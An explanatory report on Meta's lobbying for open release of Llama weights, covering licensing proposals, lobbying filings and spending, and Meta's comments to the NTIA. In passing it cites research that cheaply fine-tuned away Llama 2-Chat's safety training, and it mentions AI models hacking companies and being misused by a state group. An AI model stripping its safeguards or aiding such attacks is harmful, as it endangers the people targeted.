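# Meta's lobbying in Washington for the open release of Llama models, 2023 to 2025

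## Why did Meta release Llama's weights, and who wanted such models licensed?

Llama is a family of large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that Meta Platforms released between 2023 and 2025. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Its main American rivals in AI kept their best models on their own computers and sold access to them, whereas Meta let people download Llama and run it themselves. Some members of Congress and some of those rivals wanted the US government to require licenses for the most capable models. Meta worked in Washington to prevent this and other limits on how it distributed Llama. It used registered lobbyists, coalitions with other companies, a long submission to a Commerce Department inquiry and public statements by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

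### What a developer gives away with the weights

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts billions of weights until the model predicts text well. The weights then determine how the model responds to a prompt. The code needed to run a model is short by comparison and easy to get, so whoever has the weights in practice has the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, usually under a licence and without the training data. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers send requests to the developer's servers through an app or an API (a connection that lets one program use another).

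The files are large but manageable. Muse Glimmer, a model that Meta released in August 2026, has 30 billion weights and would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta's engineers reduced that to less than 20 gigabytes, partly by storing each weight in four bits, and the model runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card.

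Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. The developer of a closed model can log what customers do, block an account, correct a fault for everyone at once or switch the model off. A downloaded copy runs without any connection to its developer, who therefore has none of these controls over it. The developer can publish a better version but cannot delete downloaded copies of the old one, and it can enforce its licence only against violators it can identify and sue.

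Anyone who has a copy of the model can also remove its safeguards by training it further. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this to Meta's own chat model for under $200, using one graphics processor (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023). The altered model refused about 1% of the harmful requests in their tests.

### From LLaMA to Muse

In February 2023 Meta offered the first Llama model only to researchers whose applications it approved. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it. In July 2023 Meta dropped the vetting and released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed commercial use. Llama 3 followed in April 2024, Llama 3.1 in July 2024, including a version with 405 billion weights, and Llama 4 in April 2025.

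Meta then shifted its priority to proprietary models it could charge for, hiring a new research team and forming a unit named Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026). The unit's first product, Muse Spark, came out about a year after Llama 4. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described it as a closed alternative to the old strategy.

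Meta has since opened part of the new family. Two Muse models have downloadable weights: Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open.

| Model | Release | How Meta distributed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Weights to approved researchers; leaked within days |
| Llama 2, 3 and 4 | July 2023 to April 2025 | Open weights under Meta's Llama licences |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | Closed at launch |
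| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Open weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence |
| Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | Through Meta's own paid services |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Open weights under the Muse Model License |
| Muse Ember | 9 November 2026 | Through Meta's API |

The larger of the two is a serious model, with 816 billion weights. Meta reported in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it runs on two linked Apple desktop computers. But it is somewhat less capable than the models Meta sells. Three days earlier, in *Muse Wonder* (2026), the company had announced Muse Wonder and Wonder Full as its most capable models, and it did not release their weights.

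Meta has always described Llama as "open source", but its licences restrict who can use the models and for what. Under the Llama 2 licence, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needed separate permission from Meta, which Meta could refuse. That threshold applied to a few very large competitors and almost nobody else. Meta also banned certain uses, including weapons development and other military work, and at first barred licensees from using Llama's output to improve rival language models, a rule it relaxed with Llama 3.1. In September 2024, it withheld the licence for Llama 3.2's image-reading models from people and companies based in the European Union, and it kept that exclusion for Llama 4.

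In July 2023 the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, objected that Llama 2 did not qualify. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing* mentions the dispute. An open-source licence may not discriminate between users or between purposes, and Meta's licence discriminated on both grounds. Critics also complained that without the training data, outsiders can alter a model but cannot reproduce it or check what went into it.

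The "open source" label can help a company politically. Programmers and governments have relied on open-source software for decades, so a proposal to restrict "open-source AI" sounds like an attack on something familiar and useful. The label can also carry legal advantages. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) pointed out that the EU's AI Act spares truly open-source models some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks. Glimmer's Apache licence removes the objection to licence terms for that model. The developer Simon Willison, in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), called it a step up from the "janky" Llama licences. The objection about training data still applies, since users of Glimmer do not get everything that went into making it.

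### Why give the model away?

Zuckerberg gave his reasons in a July 2024 essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". The essay made him an unexpected champion of the idea, according to *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (Pigman, 2024). Much of it is about benefits to developers and to the world, but Zuckerberg is also unusually frank about the commercial argument.

Zuckerberg did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI as it already depended on Apple. Meta reaches its users largely through phones whose rules Apple sets, and he complained that Apple's fees and restrictions had kept his company from building what it wanted. For Llama to become an industry standard that no rival controlled, many other companies had to build on it, adding tools and making it cheaper to run. Meta would then use those improvements. He cited Meta's earlier decision to publish its data-centre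 designs, which he said had saved the company billions of dollars as suppliers standardised on them.

He argued that releasing Llama cost Meta little because selling access to models was not its business. Meta earns its money from advertising, while OpenAI and others had to charge for models that now had a free substitute. He also argued that AI was so competitive that giving away any one model would not give up much of an advantage. In the same essay, he accused several closed developers of lobbying governments against open source.

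Those are sound business reasons, but they hold only while Meta is not selling models and judges them safe to release. Zuckerberg told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would stop releasing weights if a model's capabilities changed in kind and release seemed irresponsible. He repeated this reservation more prominently on 30 July 2025, writing in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases.

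By late 2026 the first condition no longer held either. Meta charges outside developers for Muse Ember by the amount of text they process, at prices listed in *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), so a free copy of its best model would compete with its own product. Kitson reported that Alexandr Wang, who speaks for Meta on AI, said in October 2026 that security and performance are why the company generally does not open its most advanced technology. It is hard to tell how much of this is caution and how much is revenue, since both are now reasons for Meta to keep its best models closed.

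Zuckerberg argued publicly for open models again in a second essay in August 2026, warning against a few companies or governments controlling advanced AI and calling on the US government to lower the regulatory obstacles to open models. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) quoted Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who agreed with him that open-source AI is valuable but objected that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta designed, even fully open ones.

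### The senators' letter and the case for licences

OpenAI, a competitor of Meta, was the first to push for licences. On 16 May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would set up a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could revoke the licence of a developer that failed to meet safety standards. Altman added that new rules should not stop smaller companies, researchers or open-source projects from innovating, so he was not asking for a ban on open weights. But Meta intended to build models above his threshold, which would have needed a licence.

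The subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg three weeks later, on 6 June. In their letter (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), they put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely, because the release had so little protection. They said Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk beforehand, and they contrasted its thin documentation with what OpenAI had published about GPT-4.

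The senators' evidence of actual harm was modest. LLaMA would write a message from a supposed son begging a parent for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Stanford researchers had built a chatbot, Alpaca, on LLaMA and soon took it offline because it gave false and troubling answers. The comparison with ChatGPT was a little unfair, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests and LLaMA was a raw research model, but it was the raw model that had reached the public. The senators had a better argument about future harm, which was that a developer can update a closed model when people abuse it, whereas LLaMA would "always be available to bad actors".

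The senators sent Meta nine questions, with a deadline of 15 June. These included how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what it had done to trace misuse since the leak, whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API instead, and whether it had any policy for deciding that a model was too capable to release. The senators also conceded that open access lets more people find and fix flaws, and that concentrating AI in a few companies could entrench the firms that already dominate technology.

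Meta did not narrow its releases after the letter, whatever it told the senators in private. Llama 2 came out six weeks later and was available to far more people than LLaMA, which Meta had released to approved researchers. The question about a release policy remained relevant, though. In 2026 Meta reported that it had tested Muse Spark Open against thresholds in a written safety framework before releasing it, and Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent board would have power to approve the criteria, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta wrote those thresholds itself, whereas a licensing regime would have given the government a say in them.

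Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing regime on 8 September 2023, in a one-page outline for a "U.S. AI Act". Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body, which could audit them. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The senators also wanted to let people sue AI companies whose models violated their privacy or civil rights or caused other harm that a court could recognise.

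The outline did not prohibit open weights, and an open-weight developer could easily have met some of its conditions. Meta can test a model before release as thoroughly as OpenAI can, and it can keep records of its training data. After release, however, Meta cannot see how strangers use the model, so it learns of incidents only if someone reports them. If managing risk includes correcting dangerous faults, Meta cannot do that in copies it does not hold. Revoking the licence, the sanction Altman had proposed, would stop the next model but leave the last one in circulation. The outline also did not specify whether Meta would be legally liable for a version that someone else had altered.

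The scope of the proposed licensing rules was a smaller worry in 2023, when Llama 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4. By July 2024 Meta was presenting Llama 3.1 as a match for the leading closed models, and the model would very probably have needed a licence under those rules.

A developer cannot correct or withdraw open weights after release, which makes licensing them awkward but is also the best argument for it. Anyone hoping to prevent harm must act before release, and the developer has commercial reasons to judge its own model safe. Governments already require advance approval for medicines and aircraft on similar grounds. But a licence is a fixed cost that a large company bears more easily than a small one, any capability threshold would be partly arbitrary, and an American licence would not cover weights that foreign developers publish. In 2023, weighing these arguments depended mostly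 on forecasts of harm, because the known abuses were petty. Those forecasts look more credible now. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by August 2026 AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies on at least three occasions. Wang concedes part of the senators' point when he cites security as a reason to hold back Meta's best models, though he does not concede that a government agency should make the decision.

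### The campaign against licences

Meta's most important ally was IBM, which sells AI services to businesses and builds much of its software on open-source code. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, had testified beside Altman in May 2023, as Hawley's office noted in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). She argued for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Later that year, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, publicly and explicitly opposed a licensing regime. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would shut out open competitors.

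In December 2023 IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance with more than 50 other members, including the chipmakers AMD and Intel, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, several universities and NASA. Most of its announced work was technical, such as shared tools for testing models. But the founders also promised to inform policymakers about the benefits and risks of AI and about "precision regulation", a phrase IBM had used at the Senate hearing. A university could join for the testing tools without lobbying Congress. The alliance was useful to Meta partly because a defence of open models carries more weight from a group of laboratories and universities than from Meta alone.

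In May 2024, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* that IBM and Meta were leading a wider, loosely coordinated campaign. It also included the chipmaker Nvidia, smaller AI start-ups, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They told lawmakers that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to human survival, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

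Bordelon credited the campaign with changing minds, and his two main examples were the leaders of the House task force on AI. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by cutting-edge AI and called for regulation. A year later he told Politico that fear of advanced models might be justified, but that before legislating he "would need to know what is the threat". Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called licences for advanced AI "the wrong path" and said scepticism about them was spreading among his colleagues. Bordelon noted that Obernolte had been talking with IBM and its allies for months.

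This is decent evidence that the mood in Congress had shifted, and weaker evidence that lobbying shifted it. Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and could form a view without IBM. Lieu gave his own reason, the lack of a specific threat, which was a fair description of the record in early 2024. There were also lobbyists on both sides. In October 2023 Bordelon had reported on a network of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies, with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose backers were much more worried about catastrophic risk and more sympathetic to licences. Meta's side had more money, however. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) found that even in 2025 the specialist AI companies spent far less on lobbying than Meta and the other technology giants.

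The licensing framework never became law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, but they did not need its permission. The order left the question of open weights to a Commerce Department inquiry. In May 2025 Altman, who had been the best-known supporter of licensing in the industry, told the Senate Commerce Committee that making companies get government approval before releasing AI models would be disastrous for American leadership. Hawley and Blumenthal still wanted government review before deployment. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to an Energy Department testing programme before deployment or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

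## What do Meta's lobbying filings show?

Meta reported spending about $70 million on federal lobbying from 2023 to 2025, and its spending rose each year. The company disclosed in its filings that its lobbyists talked to Congress and the White House about AI. How much of the money went toward defending open weights is unknown, because the law does not require Meta to report it and Meta describes its AI lobbying in very general terms.

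### What the law requires

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires lobbying firms, and companies with lobbyists on staff, to register with Congress. According to the registration form filed by McGinley LLC, one of Meta's outside firms, a lobbying firm registers separately for each client, while a company with in-house lobbyists registers for itself. Under the law, a paid advocate counts as a lobbyist if they make more than one "lobbying contact" for a client and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A lobbying contact is a communication about legislation, regulation or policy with a member of Congress, a congressional aide or a fairly senior executive-branch official. Accounts below a quarterly threshold are exempt. ProPublica puts the threshold at $3,000 for a firm and $13,000 for an organisation with its own lobbyists, and both amounts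 rise with inflation.

Meta's best-known advocates of open models were executives. Under the one-fifth rule, Zuckerberg could argue for Llama in a senator's office without registering as a lobbyist, as long as lobbying took up less than a fifth of his working time. Neither he nor LeCun was among the 14 people Meta named as its lobbyists in early 2025.

Every registrant files a quarterly report, called an LD-2, which must give its total lobbying spending (or, for a firm, its income from the client), the general issue areas, the specific issues within each area, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists' names. The statute requires bill numbers and particular executive actions "to the maximum extent practicable". But a company does not have to divide its spending between issues, name the officials its lobbyists met or disclose its position, such as whether it supported a bill,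 opposed it or wanted one clause changed.

The spending total is a good-faith estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000, which filers can calculate in one of three ways. Method A uses the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definitions and covers only federal lobbying. Method B is for non-profits that already report lobbying to the tax authorities. Method C uses the tax rule that stops businesses from deducting lobbying costs. That rule also covers lobbying of state governments and campaigns to sway the public on legislation, but it leaves out contacts with most agency officials below the top ranks. Meta can choose between A and C. Two companies that did identical work in Washington could report quite different totals if they used different methods.

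The lobbying disclosure law does not cover some of Meta's most important advocacy. A reply to a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, is not a lobbying contact if the notice invites public comment and the reply goes to the official named in it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published such a notice in February 2024 for its inquiry into open-weight models. Meta's long submission, the fullest case it made to the government for open weights, was therefore almost certainly not a lobbying contact and may not appear in its lobbying reports. The staff time behind it would count as lobbying only if Meta also intended the work for use in private lobbying. A private meeting with the head of the NTIA on the same subject would have been a lobbying contact. The law also exempts published articles, such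 as Zuckerberg's 2024 essay, and testimony to congressional committees.

### How much Meta spent

Axios put Meta's lobbying spending at $19.3 million in 2023 and $24.2 million in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, TikTok Fuel Advocacy As Lobbies Eye New Tax, Trade Fights* (2025) gave $24.4 million for 2024, as did Issue One, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on social media. The difference is probably due to rounding, since Axios's figure for the last quarter was also slightly lower than Issue One's. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, a DeepLearning.AI article citing Bloomberg, put the 2025 total at $26.29 million, more than any other company spent.

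| Year | Total | Quarters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $19.3 million | $9.9 million in the first half; about $4.7 million in Q3; $4.7 million in Q4 |
| 2024 | $24.4 million | $7.64 million in Q1; about $11.2 million in Q2 and Q3 together; $5.6 million in Q4 |
| 2025 | $26.3 million | $7.99 million in Q1; $5.96 million in Q2; $5.8 million in Q3; $6.5 million in Q4 |
| 2026 | Incomplete | $7.08 million in Q1 |

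The figures for the third quarter of 2023 and the middle of 2024 are the annual totals minus the other quarters. Meta reported its spending for the second quarter of 2025 twice. Quiver Quantitative recorded $5.77 million from one filing and $5.96 million in another entry. The higher figure fits the annual total better.

Journalists tended to link Meta's high-spending quarters to the political or legal fights it faced at the time. When Meta reported a record $7.6 million for early 2024, *Meta Shatters Lobbying Record as House Passes TikTok Ban* (Shaw, 2024) linked the spending to the bill against TikTok, a Chinese-owned competitor. A year later, Axios (2025) linked $8 million in spending to the government's antitrust case against Meta. Meta itself attributed the 2024 increase largely to its lobbyists' pay and the timing of some operating costs, according to Lauren Feiner's report for The Verge,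 which TechYes republished.

Later filings support Meta on this. Its first-quarter spending was high again in 2025 and 2026, at between $7 million and $8 million, while spending in the later quarters with available figures was about $5.5 million to $6.5 million. A regular annual payment is a more likely cause of this pattern than a new political emergency every January. The figures therefore don't support treating the record spending in the first quarter of 2024 as a sign of how much Meta cared about the NTIA's inquiry into open weights, which was collecting comments that quarter. Meta had a larger lobbying operation in 2025 than in 2023, but it had many reasons to want one.

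### The first quarter of 2024

The most detailed attempt to isolate the AI lobbying is Transformer's *Meet Meta's AI lobbying army*. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, went through the reports for the first quarter of 2024 and picked out the lobbyists and firms that listed AI among their subjects. It divided Meta's $7,640,000 into three parts:

| Part of the total | Amount | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
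| Meta's in-house lobbying | $6,693,750 | 88% |
| Seven outside firms whose reports mentioned AI | $315,000 | 4% |
| Fourteen outside firms working only on other issues | $631,250 | 8% |

The in-house amount equals the total minus payments to outside firms. This is the right calculation because a company's own LD-2 total already includes those payments, so adding the firms' income would count the same money twice.

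The 4% does not measure Meta's lobbying on AI, let alone on open weights, because an outside firm reports one fee for all its work for a client. Meta paid Jeffries Strategies, one of the firms Transformer identified, $45,000 in every quarter from late 2022 to early 2024, according to ProPublica's copies of the firm's reports. The fee stayed the same when the firm added AI to its list of subjects in the second quarter of 2023, and a bill on labelling AI-generated content in the fourth. The 4% also leaves out Meta's own lobbyists, who handled AI along with nearly everything else the company cares about.

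Counting the whole $7.64 million as AI lobbying is a much larger error in the other direction, because it includes money Meta spent on tax, privacy and child safety. Transformer thought it likely that a substantial fraction of the in-house spending concerned AI, but acknowledged that the reports allow no exact split. Even a good estimate for AI would not show how much Meta spent on open weights, because AI lobbying also covers deepfakes, copyright and liability. That amount could be a few tens of thousands of dollars for the quarter or a few million.

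Transformer counted 30 lobbyists working for Meta on subjects that included AI, half of them in-house and half at outside firms. A year earlier, Meta had no outside lobbyists working on AI. The Jeffries reports are consistent with this. The report for early 2023 does not mention AI, but the next one does. It covers the months when Altman called for licences and Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Zuckerberg.

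Several of the 30 had worked for politicians who were shaping AI policy. Daniel Kidera and Sonia Gill were former aides to Chuck Schumer, who was leading the Senate's work on AI. Chris Randle had been legislative director to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, who had announced the House task force on AI. Courtney Temple had been legislative director to Senator Thom Tillis, and Luke Albee had been chief of staff to Senator Mark Warner. Tillis and Warner had recently proposed a bill on AI security. Meta also had a link to Donald Trump through Rick Dearborn, a partner at the firm Mindset Advocacy who had been Trump's deputy chief of staff. These connections could get Meta a hearing in influential offices, but they are not evidence of what anyone said there.

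| Company, Q1 2024 | Lobbyists listing AI | Total lobbying spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 68 | $2.56 million |
| Meta | 30 | $7.64 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | 23 | $3.65 million |
| OpenAI | 11 | $340,000 |
| Anthropic | 5 | $100,000 |

Meta spent about 22 times as much on lobbying as OpenAI, but its advantage in AI lobbying was smaller, because nearly all of OpenAI's lobbying concerned AI while Meta also lobbied on issues affecting its social networks. Meta paid outside firms that mentioned AI in their filings slightly less than OpenAI's entire lobbying budget, and those fees covered other subjects too. Eight of Alphabet's 23 lobbyists worked only for Waymo, its self-driving car business.

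Microsoft, which had publicly supported licences for highly capable models in 2023, had 68 AI lobbyists to Meta's 30, so Meta did not simply outnumber its opponents. However, neither company's lobbyists were all working on licensing. The advocacy groups most worried about AI risk were much smaller. The Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy together had ten registered lobbyists and spent less than $190,000.

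Meta spent $6.5 million on lobbying in the fourth quarter of 2025, while OpenAI spent $890,000, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Anthropic's spending had reached $1 million in the third quarter.

### How Meta described its lobbying

Meta's report for January to March 2025, published by the U.S. Senate as *Lobbying Report* (2025), lists ten general issue areas. Its only explicit reference to AI in general is "continued conversations on Artificial Intelligence", one of 20 entries under the heading for the computer industry. The entry appears between "manipulated media" and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Meta named 13 bodies that its lobbyists had contacted on those 20 subjects, including both chambers of Congress, the White House, the Commerce Department and the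 Education Department. It did not have to say which subjects it raised with which body, so the report doesn't show whether its lobbyists discussed AI with the Education Department or another listed subject, such as bullying.

Two entries under trade, "Commerce export regulations - emerging technology" and "Export controls", may also concern models. The Commerce Department regulates exports of AI chips, which Meta buys in large numbers, and has considered controls on model weights, so the entries could refer to either.

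Meta used the same phrases in its *Lobbying Report* (2025) for April to June. It was still using them in its report for the first quarter of 2026, according to the text that Quiver Quantitative reproduced. Meta did not mention Llama, open source or model weights in any of these three reports.

Much of this wording is plainly copied from one quarter to the next, which is a reason not to read much into any one line. Both 2025 reports misspell the name of Greg Maurer, the lobbyist who signed them, in the same place. A stray quotation mark after an entry on payments regulation stayed in the filings from early 2025 into 2026. Shaw noticed in 2024 that Meta's entries on cybersecurity, data security and election integrity resembled the arguments for banning TikTok, a ban Meta had denied lobbying on. But Meta used the same entries word for word in 2025, when the ban was already law. The entry "Continued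 conversations on Artificial Intelligence" is equally weak evidence that Meta was pressing a particular case in a particular quarter.

Copying does not fully explain the vagueness, though, because Meta did revise other entries. By 2026 it had changed "renewable energy policy" to "energy policy and permitting reforms". It also named AI bills when it lobbied on them:

- In early 2024 its lobbyists worked on bills about AI labelling, deceptive AI and whether Section 230 protects AI products, according to Transformer.
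- In the second quarter of 2025 Meta added the NO FAKES Act, on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses; the AI Whistleblower Protection Act; and the RISE Act, which would limit AI developers' liability in some professional uses.
- By early 2026 it had added the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for relief from federal rules, and the GAIN AI Act, on exports of advanced chips.

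None of these bills would require a licence to release model weights. In 2023, Meta had no bill number to cite for the Hawley–Blumenthal licensing framework, which was only a one-page outline. The two senators' Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, which would require government testing before deployment, did have a number, but Meta left it out of the dozens of bills it listed in the first quarter of 2026. Meta may have thought the bill was too unlikely to pass to be worth lobbying on. Its lobbyists may also have discussed the bill and reported it under the general heading of AI, although the law requires them to list bill numbers wherever practicable.

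In its review of the 2024 disclosures, Axios listed "the open-versus-closed source debate" among the subjects on which technology companies had lobbied, but did not name the companies. The form allows a company to list "open source" among its specific issues. Meta used the term everywhere else, so it had no obvious reason to hide its position. Its lawyers probably prefer entries broad enough to cover anything a lobbyist might bring up, but either way the filings don't disclose that position. On its political engagement page, Meta says these filings give "details on the policy and regulatory issues important to Meta". It also summarizes its AI priorities there, calling for "pro-innovation regulation" without mentioning open models.

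Other subjects take up far more of the reports. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta named at least six bills that deal with children's safety, children's privacy or sexual abuse material. Axios (2024) judged that two of these, the Kids Online Safety Act and a companion bill on children's privacy, would affect Meta more than any competitor if they passed. The company also lobbied on foreign digital taxes, encryption, immigration, undersea cables and payments rules. *Meta Bulks Up Lobbying Power to Head Off Possible Break Up* (Moore, 2025) notes that Meta hired its first new outside firm in nearly two years in early 2025, two weeks before its antitrust trial. Meta paid another new recruit, the former Trump administration lawyer Bill McGinley, $120,000 in the second half of 2025 for work on technology companies and trade agreements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Hires Former DOGE,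 Trump Election Lawyer as Lobbyist* (2026). Counting entries is a crude measure of effort, since one meeting about model weights could matter more than ten about undersea cables. Still, open weights probably did not account for most of Meta's lobbying in any of these quarters.

The outside firms mostly repeated Meta's language. Mindset, Dearborn's firm, still used the phrase about continued conversations in its report for the second quarter of 2026, which disclosed a single $50,000 fee for work in five issue areas (Mindset Advocacy, 2026). ProPublica's *Lobbying Relationship* lists the bills that Mindset named in its filings for Meta over the years, including the AI Labeling Act and a House resolution by Ted Lieu urging Congress to focus on AI.

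Jeffries Strategies was more specific in one of its reports for Meta. Its early 2024 report did not list export controls among its trade subjects. The firm's founder, Stewart Jeffries (*Lobbying Report*, 2024), added "Export Controls" and "HR 8315 - the ENFORCE Act" in a report signed on 22 July 2024. The other entries match the earlier report almost word for word. The ENFORCE Act, introduced in May, would have given the Commerce Department clearer power to require licences for exporting AI systems, potentially including their weights. Jeffries contacted both the House and the Senate on trade that quarter, but he did not have to disclose whether he asked them to reject the bill, amend it or exempt open models.

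## What did Meta tell the NTIA, and what did the agency decide?

In March 2024 Meta told the NTIA that the government should restrict open-weight models as little as possible and agree on common safety standards before making binding rules. Four months later the agency advised against restricting weights for the time being. But it went further than Meta had asked by proposing a monitoring system that could lead to restrictions, including licences.

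### The order and the request for comment

In section 4.6 of his executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Secretary, acting through the NTIA's head, to consult the public and then advise him on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The NTIA published its questions in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February and asked for answers by 27 March. It received 332 comments, according to its report on the inquiry, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

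A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks. The order called one "dual-use" if it had at least tens of billions of weights and performed well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model counted as dual-use even if it had safeguards against such uses.

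The order's reporting rule had a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, that gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or about 38% of the threshold. Meta objected to the limit four months before it released that model, when none of its released models had reached the threshold.

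### Marginal risk

Meta mainly argued that the government should judge open release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what closed models and existing technology already make possible. By this reasoning, if a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or a closed chatbot, restricting Llama deprives legitimate users of the model without protecting anyone. Meta cited a paper from the previous month for this approach, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues.

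Meta's example was phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords or installing harmful software. Phishing is much older than language models and does harm only when someone falls for it, so Meta preferred defences such as multi-factor authentication to limits on models. The example helps Meta's case less than it seems to, because a model can make phishing cheaper and more convincing. The NTIA later judged that, in the near term, open weights might help attackers most with phishing and similar deception.

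The baseline is also a problem, because every open model becomes part of the existing technology against which people judge the next one. A series of releases could therefore add a lot of risk even if each added only a little. The NTIA partly addressed this by warning that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to distribute another.

The marginal risk was already clear for sexual images in 2024. Thorn, a child-protection organisation, told the NTIA that offenders were using open models to make abuse material. The agency agreed that open models had added to the risk from closed models and older tools, because they let people make many images quickly. These models were image generators, often far smaller than the order's definition required, so the evidence was more about open weights in general than about Llama.

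The evidence on weapons was weaker. In July 2024 the NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, offered more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give people with basic technical training meaningful help with such weapons. Some of those safeguards were filters on Anthropic's own service, and a downloaded model would run without them.

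Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI did an analysis close to the one Meta had recommended. It tested how capable a determined misuser could make the model in biology and cybersecurity. Even the enhanced model was weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and in biology it was at most slightly ahead of other open models. This is decent evidence that releasing gpt-oss added little risk, but much weaker evidence about the risk of releasing an open model that matches the best closed ones.

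Meta told the NTIA that open models would match and then exceed closed ones, and that there was no reason to believe otherwise. Its evidence was that Llama 2 beat GPT-3 on many benchmarks, which was not very impressive, since GPT-3 dated from 2020 and OpenAI had released GPT-4 before Llama 2. But if Meta was right about the trend, its argument about marginal risk becomes less reassuring, because any dangerous ability in a closed model would eventually appear in an open one.

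### Leaks and outside scrutiny

Meta also argued that keeping weights secret gives a false sense of security, because insiders can steal them and companies can leak them by accident. It cited the US prosecution of a man accused of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. It did not cite the best-known leak of a language model, that of its own LLaMA. The risk is real, but publishing weights guarantees that anyone can get them, while a spy agency that steals a model has good reason not to share it. The risk of theft is therefore a better argument for stronger security at closed developers than for open release.

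OpenAI argued the opposing case in its comment. It had worked with Microsoft to find and cut off state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it said this would have been impossible if the weights had been public. The NTIA replied that the episode also showed hackers use closed models. A later case supports both points. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets, and that the company had detected the campaign and banned the accounts.

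Meta also argued that open release makes models safer over time because many more people can look for flaws. It said it had received dozens of bug reports and suggestions since releasing Llama 2, and had used them to improve its tools and the next generation of models. Researchers had also found ways to make an older Meta chatbot, BlenderBot 2, remember false information, which helped Meta make the chatbot's successor more resistant to this.

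Meta's comparison with ordinary software was weaker. It credited the open-source community with finding and fixing four security flaws: Heartbleed, Shellshock, Spectre and Meltdown. But Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in processors with proprietary designs, so outsiders found them without open access. Shellshock was in open-source code but went unnoticed for about 25 years.

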